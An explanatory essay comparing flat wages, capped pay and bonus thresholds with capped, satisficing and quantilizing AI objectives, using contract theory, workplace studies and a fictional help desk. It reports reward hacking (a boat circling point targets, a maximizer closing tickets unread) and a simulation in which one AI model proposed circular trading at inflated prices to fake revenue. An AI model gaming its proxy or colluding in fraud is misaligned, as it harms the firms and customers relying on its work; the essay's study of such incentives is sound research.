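# Capped, satisficing and quantilizing AI objectives compared with flat wages and salary contracts

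## Pay schedules for people and objectives for AI systems

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to do something. The principal cannot watch everything the agent does, and the agent usually has interests of its own. Economists study the problem mostly in employment, but it also arises between a client and a lawyer, or a board and a chief executive. Firms pay for results less than one might expect, because they can seldom measure the results they care about, and strong pay for an imperfect measure shifts workers' effort towards whatever raises the measure. A firm may instead pay a flat wage, cap the bonus, or pay a lump sum for reaching a target. AI researchers have proposed similar limits on what an AI system pursues. A capped objective stops increasing the reward at some point, a satisficing system accepts a result that is good enough,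 and a quantilizing system chooses at random among the better of the customary actions.

*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's 2016 Nobel lecture, sets out the textbook model. An agent chooses how much effort to make, and the principal cannot see that choice. The principal pays according to the result, which depends on both effort and luck. The agent's net benefit is what the pay is worth to him minus the burden of the effort. A workable contract must make the principal's desired level of effort the agent's best choice and leave him at least as well off as his next best job would. These conditions depend on the agent's distaste for effort and his other job offers, both of which exist independently of the contract.

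The designer of an AI system faces a version of the same problem, with herself as principal and the system as agent. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the system does, and a training algorithm then finds behaviour that earns high numbers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a case in which OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the boat went round and round the targets that carried points and never finished the race.

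Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a faulty reward function to an incomplete contract. A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. In practice nobody can write one, because people fail to foresee cases, careful drafting costs more than it seems worth, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. They argue that reward functions go wrong for similar reasons, and so routinely that designers should plan for the errors instead of treating each one as a slip. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to large language models, where a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible pair of input and output. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that even a system with a perfect objective can fail its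 principals if they cannot check what it produces.

Both the employer and the designer therefore rely on a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what the principal values. In the racing example, the proxy for racing well was points. The American bank Wells Fargo used products sold to existing customers as a proxy for a healthy retail business, and measured its branch managers' performance daily. Some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge, which raised their scores and earned bonuses. According to figures Holmström cites, these accounts brought the bank only $2.6 million, while it paid $185 million in penalties and suffered a far larger loss of reputation.

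Proxy distortion is the shift of behaviour towards what raises the proxy and away from what the principal values. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system gets a high proxy score in a way its designers did not want, as the boat did. In Holmström's small model of the human case, the agent has two activities and the score is their sum, but the principal values only the first. He calls the second "manipulation". The agent may dislike manipulation on moral grounds, but if pay depends strongly enough on the score, the agent will do some of it anyway and the principal will pay for worthless output.

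Incentive power is how much pay or reward changes when the proxy score rises by one unit. How much incentive power a principal should attach to a measure depends on how good the measure is. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that a contract based on something other than the principal's real objective generally does not give ideal incentives, even to an agent who doesn't mind risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described measures by their distortion and risk, and showed how each affects a measure's value in a contract.

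### Four schedules

Here *s* is the proxy score, *w* is a fixed wage, *b* is the incentive power, *c* is a set level of the score and *L* is a lump sum. Four simple schedules cover most cases.

| Pay schedule | Pay at score *s* | What one more point adds | AI design usually set beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | *w* | nothing | an objective that ignores the score |
| Linear pay | *w* + *bs* | *b* | a maximizer of the score |
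| Capped pay | *w* + *b* min(*s*, *c*) | *b* below *c*, nothing above it | a capped reward |
| Threshold bonus | *w* if *s* is below *c*, *w* + *L* if *s* is at least *c* | nothing, except *L* at the point that reaches *c* | a satisficer |

min(*s*, *c*) means the smaller of *s* and *c*. On a graph of pay against score, the flat wage is a horizontal line and linear pay is a rising line. Capped pay rises until it reaches *c* and then stays level. The threshold bonus is a single step.

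In the right-hand column, a maximizer picks the action with the highest expected score, and a satisficer accepts any action whose expected score reaches a set level. The entry beside the flat wage is the weakest of the four. An objective that does not depend on the score gives the system no score-based reason to prefer one action to another, and nobody would build a system to do a job on that basis alone. Yet most employees, as Holmström notes, are on fixed pay, and most of them do their jobs. Economists have a theory of why firms choose flat wages, but the pay schedule alone does not explain why employees do the work.

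Real contracts mix these shapes, especially for executives. In *Paying People to Lie*, Jensen (2003) drew the typical arrangement as pay that stays flat up to a threshold at about 80% of the target, jumps there, climbs with further performance and stops rising at about 120%. The pattern has lasted, according to the pay consultancy FW Cook. Its *2025 Top 250 Annual Incentive Plan Report* (2025), based on company filings, found that 93% of the 250 largest US companies set annual executive bonuses by formula, and that 68% limit the payout to twice the target amount. The jump at the threshold is less uniform than Jensen's drawing suggests. About a third of the companies pay half the target bonus as soon as the executive reaches the threshold, while 36% start from zero there, so pay climbs without a jump.

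Jensen wanted firms to make the whole pay schedule a straight line, arguing that managers shift results around wherever it bends or jumps. He conceded that a dishonest manager could still raise his pay under a linear schedule by overstating his numbers. This matters for AI because linear pay removes the incentive to hit a particular number but not the incentive to push the number up by any means available.

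Quantilization has no obvious row in the table. A quantilizer draws at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of a base distribution, a probability distribution over actions that the designer considers ordinary and fairly safe, such as what people usually do. This is a rule for choosing an action, whereas the other columns describe what someone receives after choosing. An employer could perhaps print the rule in a staff handbook, but it is much harder to see what function from scores to wages would lead a worker to follow it voluntarily.

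### An offer and an objective

The main difference is that a pay schedule is an offer to someone who already has other motives and costs, while an objective may be all that an AI system pursues.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that human agents have their own utility functions, so a principal has to give them a reason to serve her interests. An AI system's goal comes from its designer, so at first sight there is nobody to induce. Neither of the two conditions in Holmström's model constrains the designer of a machine that pursues only its score, because the machine has no distaste for effort and no better offer to turn down. Only the payment formula remains from the contract, and it becomes the machine's entire goal rather than one consideration among several, as it is for a worker.

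Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns reward for each box it carries across a room. One day a vase of water stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function does not account for vases. A person paid per box, under a contract that also omits vases, would walk around it. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad reputation with other employers, and she would feel guilty or foolish. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call these unwritten parts of the contract implied terms, which law and custom supply. They conclude that copying a pay formula from a human contract into a robot leaves out most of the contract.

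In the second half of the distinction, LaCroix states without qualification that an artificial agent has no inherent values, and that what look like its values are objective functions somebody programmed. This fits the boat in the video game, but it fits a large language model less well, because such a model comes out of training with many settled dispositions, and a user then adds a goal in plain words. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests AI agents in 40 workplace scenarios with two sets of instructions. One version orders the agent to secure a particular outcome, for example that an analysis must show statistical significance. The other only mentions what depends on the outcome, for example that a pass from the checking script means a good chance of acceptance. The second version is more like a pay schedule, because it states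 a reward and leaves the agent to decide what to do about it.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that the stated goal does not always fully determine how an AI system behaves. It simulates a coffee trade in which AI agents run the farms, roasters and shops. In one experiment, two competing roasters were given the same revenue target, which is close to a threshold pay schedule. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could book the revenue. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, running the rival firm, rejected every such proposal, while other models often accepted.

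Every rival had the same target, so the target cannot explain why one refused and others agreed. Something from training must have weighed against agreeing, much as a bookkeeper's scruples might. It would be rash to rely heavily on this, because circular trading is a well-known fraud and a model may recognise it more readily than a shortcut that nobody has named yet. The distinction therefore still needs the word "may". Some systems are driven only by their objective, while others also have dispositions that act a little like a worker's motives. How far anyone can rely on those dispositions is an open question.

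### A support desk

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a customer service operation in which AI agents filled five roles, such as support, billing and retention. Each agent could grant a customer compensation up to its own limit, and a shared cap applied to the total for any one customer. The researchers could vary the pressure on the agents to perform, and they counted a run as a failure if payments within each agent's own limit added up to more than the cap. Ma and colleagues trace such failures to the points where the agents' work meets, because each agent often sees only its own part of the workflow. Although the service agents could look up earlier payments, they might still have overspent because of poor coordination rather than strong incentives to pursue a score.

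A fictional help desk with a single agent avoids these complications. The firm wants its customers' problems solved but cannot measure that directly, so it counts closed tickets, each of which is one customer's request for help. The agent can spend a day in four ways. The numbers are invented, and value, personal cost and pay are all in the same unit of money.

| Action | Base frequency | Tickets closed | Value to the firm | Personal cost to a human worker |
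|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful | 50% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B: brisk | 40% | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| C: expert | 9.9% | 40 | 40 | 12 |
| D: closes tickets unread | 0.1% | 500 | −1,000 | 300 |

The base frequency is the share of days on which human staff work in that way, and it can serve as a base distribution. A worker is careful on half of all days and closes tickets without reading them on one day in a thousand. The personal costs of B and C are the strain of working faster or with more skill than A requires. Closing tickets unread takes hardly any effort, so the 300 for D represents conscience and the fear of dismissal.

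The number of tickets closed equals the value to the firm for A, B and C, but not for D. A manager who checked the proxy against past records would find it exactly right on 999 days out of 1,000, and would think it perfect if her sample missed the one exception. D is so rare among people that the firm has had little reason to worry about it.

If a machine works at the desk and its only objective is the number of tickets closed, the last column is zero in every row, because the machine has no conscience and no job to lose. A maximizer picks D, which closes 500 tickets while the other options close 20, 30 and 40, and the firm loses 1,000.

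Lowering the incentive power, *b*, can help with a human worker, because *b* sets how much each ticket weighs against the costs in the last column. The machine has no such costs. Its reward for D is *w* + 500*b*, which is the highest of the four for any *b* above zero, whatever the value of *w*. The machine would therefore still close 500 tickets unread if *b* were cut to a hundredth of its original value.

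## Flat wages and the case for not paying by results

Economists used to explain weak incentive pay mainly by risk. When pay depends on results, it depends partly on luck, and a firm has to pay extra to workers who dislike that risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, found this explanation incomplete, because firms often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. They argued that most jobs involve several tasks, so paying for one changes how much attention workers give the others.

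They illustrated this with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and spoken communication in favour of the narrow skills on the test. The opponents thought a fixed wage was better than pay based only on the part of teaching that tests can measure.

### Two tasks and one measure

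Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the critics' point for a contractor who remodels a house. He spends *m* hours on finishing on time and *u* hours on care, which includes courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. The homeowner can measure his punctuality but not his care. She pays him *w* + *bs*, where the score *s* rises with *m* and does not depend on *u*.

The contractor's tiredness depends only on his total hours, *u* + *m*, so an hour of care tires him as much as an hour spent on punctuality. Up to a certain total he would rather work than sit idle, and he needs extra pay only to go beyond it. The homeowner values both care and punctuality, but a job done with no care is worth nothing to her, however punctual it is.

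Under these assumptions, the best linear contract has an incentive power, *b*, of zero, even if the contractor does not mind risk. The result therefore does not depend on the older explanation.

To see why, suppose *b* is zero. The contractor works as many hours in total as he finds comfortable and gains nothing by favouring one task, so he is content to divide his time as the homeowner asks. Now let *b* be slightly above zero. Punctuality earns him money and care doesn't, though an hour of each is equally tiring, so he moves all his time to punctuality and the job becomes worthless. If *b* is negative, he loses money by being punctual, so he moves all his time to care and ignores the deadline, which is also worse for the homeowner than a sensible mixture.

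An example with invented numbers shows how abrupt the change is. Suppose the contractor is comfortable with eight hours a day, a day of *T* hours costs him ½(*T* − 8)², and the value of the day's work is *u* × *m*. The surplus is this value minus his cost. Wages don't affect the surplus, because they only move money from one party to the other.

With a flat wage and an instruction to split the day evenly, the surplus is 4 × 4 = 16. If the homeowner instead pays 1 for each measured hour, the worker works nine hours, spends none of them on care, and the surplus is −0.5. Paying 0.01 per hour would lower the surplus by nearly as much, because the worker would still spend no time on care.

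This result holds only if the unmeasured task is essential. If the day's value were *u* + *m* instead, punctuality could make up for missing care. The flat wage would give a surplus of 8, while a payment of 1 per measured hour would give 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, so the homeowner would do better to pay for punctuality and accept the carelessness.

A flat wage also works only if the contractor will do some work without being paid for each hour of it. If he were unwilling to do any such work, a flat wage would get no work out of him, and pay for punctuality would get punctual work without care. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that single-task models could safely ignore this unpaid effort because it made no difference to the best contract. With two tasks, it can determine which contract is best, since unpaid effort may be the only source of whatever the principal cannot measure.

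In most real jobs the two tasks compete less completely. A contractor who spends an extra hour on the schedule may give up only part of an hour of care. For this case Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a more general formula, which becomes quite simple if the measure contains no random error:

*b* = *v*ₘ − *d* × *v*ᵤ

Here *v*ₘ is the value of one more hour on the measured task, *v*ᵤ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task, and *d* is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. If both kinds of hour are worth 1 and *d* is 0.6, the best *b* is 0.4. The firm should pay for measured work, but at well under its full value, because each extra hour of it displaces 0.6 of an hour of unmeasured work.

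If an unmeasured hour is worth 2, the formula gives −0.2, so the firm would want to fine the worker for measured output. In practice, a worker could usually avoid the fine by holding down his score without making himself worse off. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the firm may then do best to pay nothing for the measured task, even though the task is useful and the firm can measure it perfectly. So a flat wage can be best even if a job done without care is worth something. The formula still assumes that the worker puts some unpaid effort into the unmeasured task, since otherwise paying for measured output would displace nothing.

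Holmström later gave an intuitive reason for cutting pay at least slightly below full value. Suppose a salesperson can either sell more or protect the firm's reputation, and receives the full value of each sale. Her last sale is barely worth the effort, so the firm loses almost nothing if a slightly lower commission leads her to skip it. She spends part of the saved time on reputation, where another hour is still worth more than the effort it takes. A small cut therefore benefits the firm and loses it almost nothing, although each further cut loses it more than the last.

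### How strongly to pay for a distorted measure

In the contractor's case, the score leaves out a task. A score can also reward the wrong mix of tasks, which Baker calls distortion. A small model like his shows how the best strength of incentives depends on distortion.

The agent chooses how much effort to put into each of several activities, and *e* is the list of these efforts. The list *f* contains the value to the principal of one unit of each activity, and *g* contains the amount one unit adds to the score. The total value is *f*·*e*, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the score is *g*·*e*. The cost to the agent is ½|*e*|², half the sum of the squared efforts, so each further unit of an activity costs more than the last.

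With pay of *w* + *b*(*g*·*e*), the agent maximizes *b*(*g*·*e*) − ½|*e*|² by choosing *e* = *bg*. He therefore divides his effort in proportion to the score's weights, *g*, regardless of what the principal values. The strength of the incentive, *b*, determines only how much effort he supplies.

Putting *e* = *bg* into value minus cost gives a surplus of *b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²|*g*|². The first term grows in proportion to *b* and the second in proportion to its square, so beyond some point stronger pay does harm. The surplus is largest at

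*b*\* = *f*·*g* / |*g*|²

For a perfect proxy, *g* equals *f* and *b*\* is 1, so the agent receives the full value of what he produces. If *f*·*g* is zero, raising the score has no net effect on the principal, and *b*\* is also zero.

Let *f* be (1, 1) and *g* be (3, −1). The principal values both activities equally, but each unit of the first adds 3 to the score and each unit of the second subtracts 1. At a support desk, the second activity might be following up with customers, which keeps tickets open longer. Then *f*·*g* = 3 − 1 = 2, |*g*|² = 9 + 1 = 10, and *b*\* = 2/10 = 0.2.

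| Incentive power *b* | Efforts | Score | Value | Cost to agent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | (0.6, −0.2) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | (1.2, −0.4) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | (3, −1) | 10 | 2 | 5 | −3 |

A negative effort means that the agent works against the activity, for instance by discouraging customers from writing back. At *b* = 1 the score is 10, five times its level at *b* = 0.2, but the surplus has fallen to −3. Value has risen from 0.4 to 2, so a principal who looks only at results might be pleased. The loss comes from the agent's costs, which she has to cover in his wage to keep him. Any *b* above 0.4 is worse than a flat wage, even though this agent does no work on a flat wage.

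If the principal could choose the efforts, she would pick (1, 1), for a surplus of 1. The best linear contract achieves a fifth of that. The ideal efforts would produce a score of 3 − 1 = 2, the same as at *b* = 0.2, so she cannot tell from the score alone whether the agent chose them.

To add unpaid effort to the model, suppose the agent is comfortable doing (0.5, 0.5) and bears a cost only for departing from it. The surplus then rises by 1 at every level of *b*, while *b*\* stays at 0.2. A flat wage now gives a surplus of 1, the best incentive gives 1.2 and full-strength pay gives −2. A principal who could not estimate *f* and *g* reasonably well might sensibly choose the flat wage, giving up 0.2 to avoid the chance of losing 3.

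The formula can also include risk. If the score contains random error of variance σ² and the agent's risk aversion is *r*, the denominator becomes |*g*|² + *r*σ², which lowers *b*\* further. If the agent is indifferent to risk, *r* is zero and distortion is the only reason to weaken the incentive.

### The support desk under linear pay

The formula for *b*\* assumes that *f* and *g* stay the same however the agent behaves. This is a serious limitation at the fictional help desk, where tickets closed match value for every action except D. A manager who estimated *f* and *g* from ordinary days would find them identical and get *b* = 1 from the formula.

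A human worker at the desk weighs what each action pays against the burden it puts on him. The fixed wage *w* is the same for all four actions, so it does not affect his choice.

| Action | Pay minus personal cost | At *b* = 0.4 | At *b* = 0.6 | At *b* = 0.65 | At *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful | 20*b* | **8** | 12 | 13 | 20 |
| B: brisk | 30*b* − 5 | 7 | **13** | 14.5 | 25 |
| C: expert | 40*b* − 12 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 28 |
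| D: closes tickets unread | 500*b* − 300 | −100 | 0 | **25** | **200** |

Moving from A to B closes ten more tickets at an extra cost of 5, so the worker prefers B once *b* exceeds 0.5. Moving from B to D closes 470 more tickets at an extra cost of 295, so he prefers D once *b* exceeds 295/470, or about 0.63. He would prefer C to B only above 0.7, and by then he has already switched to D. He therefore works carefully below 0.5, briskly between 0.5 and about 0.63, and closes tickets unread above that.

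The surplus, measured as value minus personal cost, is 20 for A, 25 for B, 28 for C and −1,300 for D. C is the best action for the two parties together, but no linear contract produces it. The manager who sets *b* = 1 still has good reason to expect C, because the worker would choose it at that rate if A, B and C were the only possibilities.

A flat wage gives 20. The worker is willing to be careful without extra pay because A has no personal cost, so the desk satisfies the condition about unpaid effort. The best linear contract gives 5 more, provided the firm keeps *b* in the narrow range where the worker chooses B.

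The position of that range depends on the worker's scruples, which the firm cannot observe. Suppose *b* is 0.6 and a few of the staff put the personal cost of D at 250 instead of 300. For them D is worth 50 and B only 13, so they close tickets unread. The surplus from each of them falls from 20 under the flat wage to −1,250. One such worker cancels the gain from 254 colleagues who respond to the incentive as the firm hoped. Unless the firm is very sure of its staff, it does better with the flat wage, even though few of them in this example have weak scruples.

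### Evidence from workplaces

Output pay can work very well where the measure is good. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) studied Safelite, the largest installer of car windscreens in the United States, as it moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates during 1994 and 1995. The new scheme paid them about $20 for each piece of glass they fitted, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. Lazear had monthly records for about 3,700 installers, most of whom worked under both systems.

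Output per worker rose by 36% after he allowed for the month and year. When he compared each installer only with their own record, the rise was 20%, which he attributes to incentives. Much of the rest came from changes in the workforce, since fast installers had more reason to stay. Pay for a given worker rose by 9.6%, so the firm and its installers shared the gain about equally.

Safelite did not assign the new pay at random, and new managers had arrived shortly before the change. But the firm phased in piece rates over 18 months, which let Lazear separate their effect from firm-wide changes over time. The gains also grew with time instead of fading, so they are hard to attribute to general enthusiasm for a new scheme.

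Quality did not suffer noticeably, which fits the two-task theory because Safelite was in effect paying for both tasks. A badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon, and the firm knows who fitted it. The installer had to replace it in his own time and pay for the new glass before he could take on any paid work. Lazear says that the case for piece rates was unusually strong there and that managerial or professional jobs may be less suitable.

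Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, looked for the opposite situation, in which the employer could see quantity but not quality. They ran experiments in five factories in Fujian, China, with 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The factories recorded each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5% of the goods and kept no record of who had made a faulty item. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and noted the worker responsible.

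After a baseline period, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, set on average 24% above normal output. The others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped letters. Output was 16.2% higher with the bonus than with encouragement alone. The defect rate, meaning the share of possible mistakes that workers made, averaged 0.9% in the baseline period, 1.2% with encouragement and 1.6% with the bonus.

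Nearly all of this came from workers whose normal pay was a flat hourly wage. Compared with the encouragement period, the bonus raised their output by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Among workers already on piece rates, output rose by only 3.7% and the change in defects was too small to distinguish from chance. Hong and colleagues kept this difference as a main finding in their 2018 published version. They suggest that piece-rate workers were already close to their limit. Those workers may also have been trading quality for speed for years, which an experiment of about three days would not show. The researchers did not assign workers to a type of base pay, so differences between the factories could explain some of the gap.

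This is strong evidence that paying for quantity draws effort away from unseen quality, but it does not show that the factories should have kept to flat wages. Output rose even after Hong and colleagues subtracted the defective units. Whether the scheme was worthwhile depends on how much a faulty alarm harms its buyer and on the cost of the bonus, which added roughly 40% to base pay. The researchers did not try to work out whether the scheme was profitable.

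Until 2007, some bus drivers in Santiago, Chile, earned a sum for each passenger and others earned a fixed wage. Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz compared similar routes in *The War for the Fare* (2015). They found that passengers waited 13% less under per-passenger pay, but that the buses had 67% more accidents per kilometre. Waits were shorter because buses bunched together less. A driver who follows close behind another bus finds few people left at the stops, so drivers paid by the passenger had a reason to keep their distance. In a 2005 working paper, Johnson and colleagues described people known as "sapos", who stood at bus stops, noted when each bus passed and sold the times to the drivers behind.

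Per-passenger pay thus reduced waiting times, even though drivers' pay did not depend on them. It also gave drivers a reason to drive aggressively. A city that tracked only passenger numbers and waiting times would have judged the scheme a success, because the harm appeared only in the accident records.

Other studies have found the trade-off to be weak or absent, and Hong and colleagues think visibility explains much of the difference. In one experiment they describe, an economics journal paid its referees to submit reports on time. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter. In another, at one of the same Chinese factories, a bonus for quantity did not harm quality on tasks where the managers could see it. Visibility does not explain everything, though.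 Hong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which workers on piece rates did better work than those on a flat wage.

The contracts that firms choose offer some indirect support. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, before costs, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive. In their theory, the difference comes from ownership. Strong pay for current sales is less dangerous with a franchisee than with a manager, because a franchisee who neglects the restaurant reduces the value of his own business rather than somebody else's.

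Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also predicts that contracts will leave out bonuses for finishing on time where quality is hard to check. These bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, and rare in home remodelling. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that another explanation is plausible: homeowners often change their plans partway through, which would make the original deadline unworkable.

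### Does flat pay buy only low effort?

Critics of flat pay can point to Safelite, where the same workers fitted 20% more glass once they were paid for each piece. The flat-wage workers in Fujian could also have worked much harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory is consistent with both findings. In their example, a contractor on incentive pay would work longer hours but spend them all on the wrong task, leaving the homeowner worse off. The argument for a flat wage largely disappears where a firm can measure everything that matters or make workers fix their own mistakes.

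Lazear points out that a flat hourly wage normally comes with a minimum standard, and that a worker who keeps falling below it loses the job. If all workers were alike, the firm could require the ideal level of output and set the wage just high enough to attract people, which would achieve as much as any piece rate. But workers differ, so a single standard is too high for the slowest and too low for the fastest, and this gives piece rates an advantage. People can also game a required level of output, as they can other targets.

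The Chinese experiment suggests that employers can get some of the missing effort with an encouraging letter, without paying for a score. Workers on flat wages produced about 21% more after receiving the letter than in the baseline period, though it promised them nothing. Across all workers, the researchers found no significant rise in defects between each worker's baseline and encouragement periods. The bonus raised output further, but it also raised defects. The letter's effect lasted through a working day, but the researchers followed it no longer than that, so it would be unwise to expect the same effect from daily letters over a year.

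A firm can also use different pay systems for different work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it should put tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another, and attach strong incentives only to the first. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for higher-level thinking. A support desk could separate password resets, which either work or fail, from complaints that take judgement to settle. It could pay for each successful reset and give the people who handle complaints a salary.

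## What makes a salaried employee work well, and what an AI system has instead

A salaried employee who handles complaints earns the same this month whether she settles them well or badly, but few employers would expect her to stop working as a result. Economists have several explanations for why employees like her keep working, and most involve later rewards.

### Orders, dismissal and careers

A salary partly buys obedience. Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, contrasted a sales contract, which specifies in advance exactly what the seller will deliver, with an employment contract, under which the worker takes a wage and lets the employer choose her tasks later, within a range she is willing to accept. He worked out when it is rational to prefer an employment contract and what limits to place on the employer's authority. Employment suits a firm that does not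 yet know what it will need and a worker who does not much mind which of those tasks she gets.

At the fictional help desk, no linear contract can get the worker to choose C, the expert way of working, but an order could. The manager could ask for C and set the salary high enough to cover its personal cost of 12. She would then have to check how the worker handles tickets, not just how many are closed, because a worker could also reach 40 by closing a few tickets unread.

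Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, explained why people work properly when an employer checks only now and then. A worker whom the employer catches shirking loses his job, which matters to him only if the job is better than what he would have without it. If he could walk straight into an equally good one, he would shirk, and so would everyone else. Suppose shirking saves him effort worth *k* a day and the employer has a chance *h* of catching him on any given day. He works properly if

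*h* × (value of having the job − value of being unemployed) ≥ *k*

Both values cover the rest of his working life. If C costs him 12 a day more than A and the chance of detection is 2%, the job must be worth at least 600 more to him than unemployment. With a 10% chance of detection, 120 is enough.

A firm can create this gap by paying more than the going wage. It must pay more if the work is harder, if dismissed workers find new jobs quickly, or if the worker expects to leave soon anyway. Once every firm raises wages, no firm offers a better job than the others, but the higher wages reduce hiring, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly. Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that all workers are alike, so dismissal carries no stigma in their model. In reality it often does, which makes the threat of dismissal stronger.

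People also work for their next job. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, modelled someone whose contract does not tie her pay to output. Employers set her wage each period by what they expect her to produce, judging from her past results. Since they cannot see how hard she works, extra effort now makes her look more able and raises her later wages. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, found mathematical errors in the model, but correcting them left its results qualitatively the same.

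Holmstrom showed that career motives can do good or harm, depending on how closely what builds a worker's reputation matches what earns the firm money. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, reviewed later research and likewise found that employers' constant assessment of managers creates both good and bad incentives. If other firms judge the help desk's staff by tickets closed, an ambitious worker has a reason to choose D even on a flat wage, because his ticket count still affects his career prospects.

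Orders, the threat of dismissal and career prospects are all incentives, so a salary is flat only in the short run. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) describe an ordinary job as an implicit contract, in which the employee performs satisfactorily and the employer keeps her on. No court would enforce this contract, so it lasts only while both sides want it to. Over several years, pay does depend on performance, but usually on somebody's judgement of it rather than a single formula.

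### Identification with the work

Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, added a motive that doesn't depend on later reward. A worker who identifies with the organisation feels worse if she falls short of what a member ought to do, so the firm can get good work from her with a smaller difference in pay between good and poor results. A worker who sees himself as an outsider may feel uncomfortable about working hard for the firm, so it has to pay him more to do it.

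The 300 that the help-desk worker sets against D partly reflects a motive of this kind, which does not come from the firm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite experiments in which very young children who had just learned a new game criticised others for breaking its rules. An employer hires people who have been learning to feel guilt and shame since childhood, and benefits from this without writing anything into the contract.

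### Scaling down a single objective

None of this applies to a machine that pursues only its score. Multiplying an objective by any positive number doesn't change the ranking of actions, so the machine at the help desk picks D for any *b* above zero.

At *b* = 0, every action earns *w*. A human worker then chooses A, but the machine's objective scores all four actions equally, so its choice depends on the tie-breaking rule its programmers gave it. If it chooses each action equally often, the firm's expected value is (20 + 30 + 40 − 1,000)/4 = −227.5. If it chose each action as often as human staff do, the expected value would be about 25, but its choices would then be based entirely on human habit and not on the objective.

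Low incentive power thus has meaning only against a second term, such as the tiredness and scruples that hold back a human worker.

A common training method changes a system in small steps proportional to the reward minus an average. A smaller reward therefore means smaller steps, and a training run of fixed length may end before the system has learned to choose D. A longer run would remove this protection.

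### A penalty for departing from a reference model

Developers of language models often add a second term to the objective. They train a model on a large amount of text, then use reinforcement learning to adjust it towards answers that score well. The score often comes from a reward model, a separate program trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The second term is a penalty that the developers subtract from this score. It grows as the system's behaviour departs from that of the reference model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

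The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL for short. Let *p*₀ be the reference model's probability of taking an action and *p* the new system's probability of taking it. The divergence is the average of ln(*p*/*p*₀) over the new system's actions. It is zero if the two behave identically, and it rises as the new system more often does what the reference model rarely did. Training then maximizes

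expected score − β × KL

where β sets the weight of the penalty. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so *s* − β ln(*p*/*p*₀) must be the same for every action. Rearranging this gives

*p* proportional to *p*₀ × exp(*s*/β)

The formula multiplies each action's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's score. The next table applies it to the help desk, with the habits of human staff as the reference.

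| Penalty weight β | A | B | C | D | Expected tickets | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, no training | 50% | 40% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 26.5 | 25.0 |
| 500 | 49.3% | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.26% | 27.3 | 23.4 |
| 100 | 42.2% | 37.3% | 10.2% | 10.3% | 75.0 | −78.9 |
| 50 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 92.9% | 466.2 | −926.6 |

Incentive power now matters because, if the score is multiplied by *b*, the solution depends only on the ratio of *b* to β. At β = 100, cutting *b* from 1 to 0.2 has the same effect as raising β to 500, lowering the chance of D from 10.3% to 0.26%. The same cut had no effect on the pure maximizer.

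Still, the penalty is a poor substitute for a worker's scruples, because it depends on how rare an action is and ignores harm. A system that always chose D would incur a penalty of 6.9β, three times the 2.3β for always choosing C, whereas the human worker's cost for D is 25 times his cost for C. If expert work were as rare among the staff as closing tickets unread, the penalty would be the same for both. A quantilizer limits how much more likely a high score can make an action, but the penalty does not. At β = 100, D is about a hundred times as likely as it was among the staff.

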